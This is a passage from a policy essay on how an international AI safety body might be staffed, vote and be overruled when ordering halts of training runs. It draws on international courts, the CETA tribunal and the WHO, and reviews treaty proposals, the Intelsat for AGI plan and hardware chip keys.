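The four remaining partners in the project could choose, but Britain, France and Japan are American allies, and Beijing would probably object. The two rivals could choose together, as two party-appointed arbitrators do when they pick a third. That produces members both sides can tolerate, but it brings back the danger of vacancies, and rivals close to a deal might prefer members unlikely to obstruct it.

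In principle, independent commissions avoid both problems. The commission that appoints judges to the Caribbean Court of Justice includes members from bar associations, universities and civil society. Regional legal experts believe the commission makes the judges more independent, and the court has often ruled against governments. But the Caribbean states are not rivals for power, and somebody still has to appoint the commissioners. The West African arrangement partly addresses this by drawing its screeners from countries without a seat. Similarly, countries outside a project, such as Switzerland or Kenya, could help choose its members because they would have less to gain from the result.

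Commercial arbitration has a method for choosing arbitrators that gives each side a say but not a veto over the whole process. Under the UN's model rules, an outside authority sends both parties a list of names, and each party crosses out the people it objects to and ranks the rest. If no one can be appointed this way, the authority chooses. A safety body could draw up a list of 12 engineers from third states and let Washington and Beijing each cross out up to three. At least six would remain, so neither government could block the appointments. The two governments should do this only once, at the start, because a government that could cross out names before each case would remove anyone who had voted against it.

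Choosing a panel by lot for each case would also make capturing a member less useful. If one of three permanent members always follows Washington, the body halts 64% of dangerous American runs. If that member is instead one of 12, and the body draws three for each case, he or she sits on only a quarter of the panels, and the body halts 83.2% of those runs on average. A government might still pressure members after the draw, so the body would want to draw them late and decide quickly.

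### Independence, accountability and open votes

Any of these members might want to keep their votes secret. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, two scholars of international courts, argue that a court cannot fully have independent judges, accountability and transparency at once. Under their narrow definitions, judges are accountable if governments can decide whether to reappoint them, and a court is transparent if outsiders can see how each judge voted. When governments control reappointment and can see the votes, a judge who wants another term has reason to vote with the government in mind. Dunoff and Pollack call this the judicial trilemma, and they based it partly on interviews with 19 current and former judges.

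The main courts strike different balances between judicial independence, reappointment and published votes. ICJ judges can seek re-election and publish their votes, which leaves their independence the most exposed. The European Court of Human Rights also publishes votes, but since 2010 its judges have not been able to seek another term. The EU's court has renewable six-year terms and keeps every vote secret. Dunoff and Pollack claim only that the ICJ's rules put its judges at risk of bending to their governments, not that the judges do so.

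Critics have called the trilemma too simple, and the Appellate Body illustrates one reason. Anonymous opinions should have protected its members, who could seek a second term, but Jennifer Hillman still lost her seat. A government can guess at a vote from the result, from questions at a hearing or from gossip. The trilemma also leaves out careers after the term ends. A Chinese engineer who voted to stop a Chinese run, and that engineer's family, might fear far more than the loss of a seat.

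The trilemma suggests that a safety body should prefer single terms, because they remove the most direct form of pressure and leave the founders free to decide on other grounds whether to publish votes. If governments insist on renewable terms, votes should be secret.

### Are split rulings obeyed less?

Publishing votes also reveals disagreement, which might give a government an excuse to disobey. Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen tested this on two regional human rights courts. They first looked at 1,272 orders that the Inter-American Court had given to 21 states, such as orders to pay compensation or change a law. States had fully carried out 55% of them. Only 80 of the 1,272 orders had drawn a dissent in the state's favour.

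Naurin and Stiansen found that states complied much less with split orders than with unanimous ones, after accounting for the type of order and for signs that the government had resisted the case from the start. On average, their model predicted full compliance with 24% of split orders and 56% of unanimous ones. A simple comparison showed no clear difference, but most split orders were about money, and states obey those more often than orders to change a law or prosecute someone.

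A study of 3,735 European Court of Human Rights judgments found that states took about five months longer to comply when at least one judge had dissented in the government's favour, and about eight months longer when three of seven had. These delays are modest, since the typical case took 51 months. The delay was about six months when the dissenter was not the judge from the state concerned. This small difference fits Calvert's argument, since a government's own judge is expected to take its side.

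Dissent may not be the cause of disobedience. Judges tend to disagree in controversial cases, which governments would resist anyway. Naurin and Stiansen calculate that an unmeasured factor only weakly linked to both dissent and disobedience could account for the Inter-American result. Most of the Inter-American Court's dissents also came from judges whom the accused governments had appointed, so they may reflect how strongly those governments intended to resist. Libya and Nigeria obeyed the ICJ despite dissents from the judges they had appointed. In *The dilemma of dissent*, published in The Loop, Naurin still concludes that courts have good reasons to keep their disagreements private.

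The finding is a reason not to give the rivals' members a vote, because American delegates would dissent from every order against an American run. If only the three members from third states vote, 57% of their orders to halt real dangers would be unanimous. The American member could still object in public, but as an adviser rather than as a dissenting voter on the panel.

### What a secret vote would hide

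Secret voting would conceal these splits, protect members from their governments and make votes harder to buy. Suppose Washington pays one of the three third-state members to spare a dangerous American run. If the member keeps the bargain, the other two will still stop the run 64% of the time. If the member takes the money but votes honestly, that figure rises to 89.6%. Washington can therefore infer very little from a stop order about whether the member kept the bargain, so it has less reason to pay.

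But secrecy also hides the votes that would reassure the public, and it is hard to maintain in a small body. Announcing a unanimous vote would reveal how every member voted, so the body could never publish the count. Members could also tell their governments privately how they had voted.

The founders of the EU's court faced a version of this problem in 1951. According to Maurice Lagrange, who drafted its statute for France, the Dutch delegation proposed letting judges publish dissents, and the other delegations refused. France then suggested adding an advocate general, an independent lawyer who publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges decide the case in secret. A safety body could likewise have its chief engineer publish an assessment of the fault, with the test results, before the members voted. Governments could then check the reasoning without knowing how each member voted. The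 engineer could not publish secret evidence, but could show it to cleared officials from each partner government.

If the members nominated by rival states advise but do not vote, the body could keep its votes secret and let advisers make their advice public. The American adviser could tell the public that the fault was real, which would carry the same weight with Washington as a vote for the halt. An adviser who feared retaliation could stay silent.

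### Letting governments overrule the body

Governments have some power over even an independent court, because they can rewrite its treaty, cut its budget or refuse to obey it. Some treaties give them a more orderly way to object. Under CETA, a joint committee of Canada and the EU can issue interpretations of the treaty that bind the tribunal, but only if both sides agree. In *Opinion 1/17 of the Court* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union found this compatible with judicial independence, on the understanding that an interpretation would not affect disputes the tribunal had already decided or begun to hear.

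That limit would also suit a safety body. Governments could change the standards for future runs, such as how reliable a monitoring program must be, but could not change them to allow a run that the body was already examining. Without this limit, ministers in Washington and Beijing could make the deal themselves instead of leaving it to their members on the body.

Governments may still sometimes think a halt is wrong. The World Trade Organization adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The equivalent for the six-state project would be to lift a halt only if all six governments publicly agreed. The United States and China could not then lift halts on each other's runs without persuading Britain, France, India and Japan. A government that objected to a halt could appeal to the others instead of defying it, but six governments that had all invested in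 the project might agree to take a risk that the rest of the world would bear.

### The EU–Canada investment tribunal

CETA combines most of these steps. Under Article 8.27, reproduced on the law firm website International Arbitration, the joint committee appoints 15 members, with five EU nationals, five Canadians and five people from third countries. But either side may fill its five seats with people of another nationality, as CMS Law-Now explained in *The protection of cross-border investments under the Canada-EU trade pact* (2016). On a safety body, China could use such a rule to appoint a Singaporean whom other governments might find easier to accept.

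Panels of three decide CETA investment cases, each with one member from the EU's group, one from Canada's and a chair from a third country. Global Affairs Canada stresses in *Frequently asked questions on CETA and modifications to Investment Chapter* that the three are chosen at random, whereas investors used to help choose the arbitrators for their own cases. Members may not work as lawyers or paid experts in other investment disputes. They serve five-year terms and can be reappointed once, so they still have an incentive to please the governments that decide on reappointment, which the European Court of Human Rights removed for its judges.

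The appeal tribunal is stricter. Blakes, a Canadian law firm, reported in *Canada And EU Move Closer To A CETA Investment Court* (2021) that it will have six members, at least two of them from outside Canada and the EU. Under rules published by Global Affairs Canada, a lottery draws one member from each of three groups for every appeal, and another lottery chooses the president from the third-country members. Appeal members serve a single nine-year term and can normally finish any case still under way when their term ends.

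Canada and the EU can let one third-country member hold the deciding vote because neither expects the other's nominee to be an enemy. The same panel would work badly for the United States and China. If an American and a Chinese delegate always voted on opposite sides, the third member would decide alone, and the panel would halt 80% of real dangers and 10% of harmless runs. In 100 runs with 30 dangers, it would miss six dangers and stop seven harmless runs, while a panel of three third-state members would miss three and stop two. If the rivals agreed not to halt runs, they could outvote the third member every time. A panel with one member from each rival and three from third states would match the lower error rates of the three-member third-state panel as long as the rivals voted on opposite sides. If the rivals voted together, the third-state members would still hold three of the five votes.

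No government has yet had to obey this investment court, because it cannot start work until every EU state ratifies the treaty. In September 2026 the parliaments of ten EU countries had still not done so, according to Euractiv's *État de l'Union* (2026). After a summit in Montreal that autumn, Canada's ambassador to the EU said Brussels had removed a reference to ratification from the joint statement, according to CP24's *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026). Opponents object mainly to giving foreign investors a court of their own, not to its mix of nationalities, so careful rules about seats do little to address their objection.

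### The World Health Organization's emergency committee

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives the affected state a voice but not a deciding vote. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general convenes a committee of experts when a disease outbreak may threaten other countries. At least one member "should" be an expert nominated by the affected state, which is an expectation rather than a strict condition. The state may also present its views to the committee but cannot ask for a delay. The experts may not take instructions from governments.

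An emergency committee advises the World Health Organization's director-general on whether an outbreak is an international emergency and what countries should do about it, but the director-general decides. In July 2022 nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. A binding committee vote would have prevented the declaration. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus was divided at its first meeting, and Tedros waited a week to declare an emergency, until the committee met again and most members supported it. Critics suspected that he was deferring to China, and the committee's split made it hard to tell whether they were right.

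Giving the decision to one person removes deadlock and vote trading, and concentrates the fight on that person's appointment. The member states elect the director-general by secret ballot with a two-thirds majority, so no single government can veto a candidate. The Administrator in the test-ban talks was a similar position, except that each of the three powers had to consent to the choice.

The WHO has had an easier task than a safety body with a veto would, because its recommendations are not binding. In early 2020 it advised against restricting travel, but many governments closed their borders to travellers from China. Even with these limited powers, it lost its most powerful member. The United States left in January 2026, after President Trump accused the organisation of mishandling the pandemic and failing to show independence from the political influence of its member states.

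## Who could order a halt under current proposals for AI projects and treaties?

Proposals for international control of AI tend to go into more detail about which training runs to restrict than about who would vote to stop one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023. The suggested limits on training ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations), so the highest was 10,000 times the lowest. The review also compares audits, inspections and incentives but has no section on voting rules.

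Three texts are specific enough to compare. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes "Intelsat for AGI", an American-led project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

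| | Draft superintelligence treaty | Intelsat for AGI | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a run? | American or Chinese inspectors before it starts, a technical body afterwards | The project's board | Governments, when the institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| By what vote? | The technical body decides, but the United States or China can veto | Simple majority, with 52% of votes for the United States | Not specified |
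| Who picks the members? | The United States and China jointly appoint the technical body's head | Each government with more than 1% of the investment sends a representative | Each government runs its own institute |
| Does nationality count? | Yes, for the council and the inspectors | Yes, through voting shares | Yes, because the institutes are national |
| Who can restart a run? | The technical body, apparently subject to the same vetoes | Probably the same simple majority | Not specified |

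### Two vetoes in the superintelligence treaty

The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as many, so the run in the six-state example would almost certainly be illegal from the start, unless the technical body used its power to exempt activities it considers safe. The power to halt therefore matters mainly for smaller runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

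Before one of these runs begins, inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site and approve it in writing. Either side can veto the run or demand changes. This hold point applies in every member country, so an Indian laboratory would need American and Chinese approval, but no Indian would have a say over an American or Chinese run.

Suppose the inspectors are independent and as accurate as the members in the earlier examples, who object to 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones. Together they would block 96% of dangerous runs and 19% of harmless ones. If the American inspector always approved American runs, the Chinese inspector would decide alone on those runs, blocking 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. If the Chinese inspector always refused, no American run could start. If the two governments agreed to approve each other's runs,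 every run could start.

Once a run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. But the United States and China sit on an Executive Council above it, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft does not exempt pause orders, so the United States could cancel a pause on an American run as soon as the body issued it.

The technical body also decides on restarts, so the same veto would seem to apply. If Washington let a pause stand, Beijing could block the decision to lift it. An American government that might have accepted a two-month delay would therefore have good reason to veto the pause rather than risk a permanent stop. The founders could avoid this by allowing vetoes of pauses but not of restarts, or by allowing neither.

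The technical body's director-general has one power that might get around the veto. In an emergency, he or she can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. Lowering the limit below the size of a particular run would in effect halt that run for a month. However, the two governments appoint the director-general for four years and can agree to a second term, so a director-general who wants to stay has a reason not to offend either. They must also agree on a successor, so either could block the appointment, as happened when the Appellate Body was disabled.

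The council also needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could block inspections of its own sites. As a last resort, the draft allows a state to take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes, against anyone developing superintelligence. The council reviews these actions, but again by consensus, so either power could block a finding against itself. Both would still be able to stop a dangerous run by force, while weaker states would have little ability to use the same right.

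Scher and colleagues argue that a council of two can change the rules faster than a larger one. They accept that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty and that governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres. But they say that an unrestricted race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be much worse for freedom.

Forethought's reasoning suggests a different objection to a council of two governments, one of them authoritarian. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because their leaders less often want to become dictators and because each member would demand checks on the others. The council has neither advantage. But a coalition without China could stop Chinese training runs only if China consented, so the coalition would have to rely on China wanting the benefits offered to outsiders.

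### An American majority in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. China could invest but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as one.

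Important decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that training produces) and what principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Stopping a training run is not listed among these decisions, so a simple majority would decide. The United States could then stop any run in the project by itself, and the other members together could not stop one without its agreement.

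Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) deliberately limits other countries' influence over the project. It argues that they need influence over only a few decisions to gain most of the benefits of an international project, and that limiting their influence makes American agreement more likely. One of the project's main aims is to build enough of a lead over competitors that its managers can slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time. That lead would make a halt easier for the United States, but only the United States could order one.

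The voting rules may also give the allies less protection than they appear to. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought all 23% of the shares on offer to later investors, only 77% would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the separate requirement for six founders to agree would then still restrain Washington on important decisions. The draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement.

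Members would need the project's approval to train models outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations. These approvals are not on the list of important decisions either, so Washington could refuse a Japanese company's run and approve an American one. Enforcing the rules against a member that ignored a refusal would need the larger majority.

The founders other than the United States would have more power to stop the project through its data centres than by voting. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" in the data centres. If technically possible, the founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted weights, which only two-thirds of them together could unlock. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds. The proposal does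 not specify whether one government could use a switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could stop a run that it could not stop by voting. If the run's weights were also locked, restarting could require six founders, and the American majority would no longer be enough.

The original Intelsat gives some reason to expect allies to gain influence over time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%. But members made most decisions unanimously, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. The proposed AGI project would also start with temporary rules, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. That may be too late for a safety veto, because the most dangerous training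 runs could happen before the allies gained a larger say.

Forethought lists many doubts about the project. It might be slow and bureaucratic, it might concentrate too much power, and its membership would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Forethought's researchers do not currently plan to continue this line of work. Scher and colleagues oppose building superintelligence for now because neither regulators nor an international standards body knows how to make it safe. If they are right, a better voting rule would not help much, because the voters could not recognise the danger. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research institute from their treaty's limits.

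### National institutes without a voting rule

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, safety institutes would decide how large a model must be to need oversight. They or other public bodies would test the model during training, at intervals the institutes approved. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure development paused. Scholefield and colleagues describe the network as having the authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions leave that to governments. In the six-state example, the institutes could find the fault in the monitoring software, but the American government would have to stop the machines.

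The treaty has no rule for disagreement among the institutes. One provision requires that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while another calls for a pause if they "determine" that it does. If three institutes were worried and three were not, the first provision would stop the run and the second would let it continue.

This could happen often. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). An institute with this view would probably be hard to convince that a much more powerful model was safe, but it might also be unable to show that the model was dangerous.

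Scholefield and colleagues also expect the institutes would need to accept each other's results, because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The American institute would then judge the American run. ITER's members accept a similar arrangement with the French regulator, but France had little to gain by letting ITER take risks, while an American institute would be deciding whether to give up part of a national lead.

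If the institutes voted, China would probably be outnumbered. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official institute when they wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The treaty would need both the United States and China in order to be effective, so its drafters would have to choose between giving each institute an equal vote, which China might reject, and some form of nationality balance.

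Critics of this kind of treaty question both its political prospects and its tests. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, expect competition and different approaches to regulation in the United States, China and the EU to prevent a binding agreement in the near future, so they would begin with voluntary commitments. Luca Righetti points out that a model that can answer difficult biology questions cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon, and would prefer tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such evidence would make the testers' nationality less important, as in Kydd's argument about warnings that the listener can check, but it would cover only the dangers that someone had thought to test for.

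### A key for every state

Governments could avoid voting on halts if each could stop AI development alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) briefly describes a scenario in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke considers this the more favourable case, but assumes for the rest of the paper that states lack such keys and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

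Governments could be given the power to shut off one another's AI chips in two main ways. Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, so that any of these governments could stop them by withholding approval. Alternatively, each rival could be able to permanently disable the other's chips. Scher and colleagues mention both as ways to discourage states from leaving their treaty, though their draft includes neither. Regular approval is much better suited to a safety veto, because the owner can use the chips again once the fault is repaired. A government would hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over a fault that might take two months to fix, and its rival would know that.

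With keys, a state no longer needs to trust a common body to issue a halt. If Beijing thinks the American monitoring software is unsafe, it can withhold approval without persuading an Indian member, revealing its intelligence sources or believing that a panel is neutral. Washington and Beijing also cannot make a deal to protect each other's runs, because Britain, France, India and Japan would still hold keys. The United States might press a smaller ally not to use its key, but it would have to press every key holder.

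Under the key arrangement, any one government could stop the others from training. The three-person council that the Soviet Union proposed in 1961 would also have given each side a veto, but over the council's own actions.

Suppose six governments judge each run separately with the same invented accuracy as before, each withholding its key for 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones. At least one would withhold its key in 1 − 0.2⁶, or more than 99.9%, of dangerous cases, but also in 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of harmless ones. Out of 100 runs, 30 of them dangerous, the governments would stop all 30 dangerous runs and about 33 harmless ones, so fewer than half of the halts would be justified. Even if each government raised a false alarm on only 2% of harmless runs, together they would stop 11% of them.

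These are honest mistakes, but a government could also withhold its key to slow down a competitor or to win a trade concession unrelated to AI. Fear of retaliation would discourage this when both rivals have valuable runs under way, but much less when only one does or when one country's economy depends more heavily on AI. China could demand a concession every time approval for the American run came up for renewal, and it would never have to admit that its safety concern was false.

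Restarting would again require trust, because someone would have to check the Americans' repair of the software. If Beijing alone decided whether the repair was good enough, the United States would have no protection against a halt that never ended. If Chinese engineers inspected the system, they might learn American secrets. The obvious solution is a panel both governments trust, with the rules on nominations, votes and terms that a hybrid design requires. The panel would decide when a halt must end, and the government that started the halt could not extend it alone.

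Finke mainly studies how governments would agree to relax a general limit on training, which is a similar problem on a larger scale. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke examined set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. A council of experts could decide when to relax the limit, but governments may care about different dangers than the experts do, such as unemployment rather than loss of control, or may be more or less cautious. Companies would also work hard to meet the council's conditions, whether or not the danger had passed.

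Finke recommends that experts in a new organisation propose the conditions within five years and that governments then approve them. If the governments cannot agree, they may extend the limit for two more years or end the agreement. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Under this plan, one government could not keep the limit in force forever by refusing to agree, whereas with keys alone it could.

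A time limit would have a similar effect on a single halt. One government's key might stop a run for 14 days, after which a majority of third-state members would have to confirm the halt or let the run continue. Governments could still respond quickly to a real emergency but would gain less from extortion. Halts would also need a quota, since governments could otherwise take turns ordering them. If each of the five other governments in the example used one 14-day halt a year against the Americans, the run would still lose ten weeks, more than it lost to the original fault.

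### Can the hardware do this yet?

The technology for keys is not ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to AI chips. The processor could enforce agreed rules, including limits on the total computation used for training, but early versions might have to be less secure. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues for such devices because there may be no organisation every party would trust to look deeply into its AI programme. If someone tried to break into the enclosure, the chip could disable itself permanently.

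Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They judged that most ways to check compliance needed years of research, although inspectors in the data centres could often do the same job. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such chips and thought a secure version would take two to five more years.

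Keys also require governments to trust the hardware. Beijing would worry that an American chip designer had left a secret way to bypass a Chinese key, and Washington would worry about Chinese chips for the same reason. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several responses, including establishing trust in existing designs, working together on a new one and using redundant or adversarial designs. Experts from both countries would have to inspect the hardware under any of these approaches. This is easier for a mixed team than judging a disputed halt, because the engineers can take their time without holding up an expensive run.

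### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The reported commitments include no power to halt a run and no rule about who would sit on a supervising body.

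Later that month, Guterres requested a framework with independent oversight, which would be closer to a safety body, but he has apparently not specified whether the overseers could order a halt or how governments would choose them. If the UN created the body, many states would expect its seats to be divided by region, as on the board of the Clean Development Mechanism, and the United States and China might easily be outvoted.

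Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to seek an agreement in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

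"Human intervention" implies that someone must be able to stop an AI system, but that could be a company or its own government. The compact's published outline does not appear to give any international body the power to order a halt. Such a power would most likely develop from the independent checks, since governments would have to decide who carries them out and what happens after a failed check. Britain could offer its own AI Security Institute, but China might see it as an arm of an American ally. The G20 includes both the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so either could keep a halt power out of the compact.
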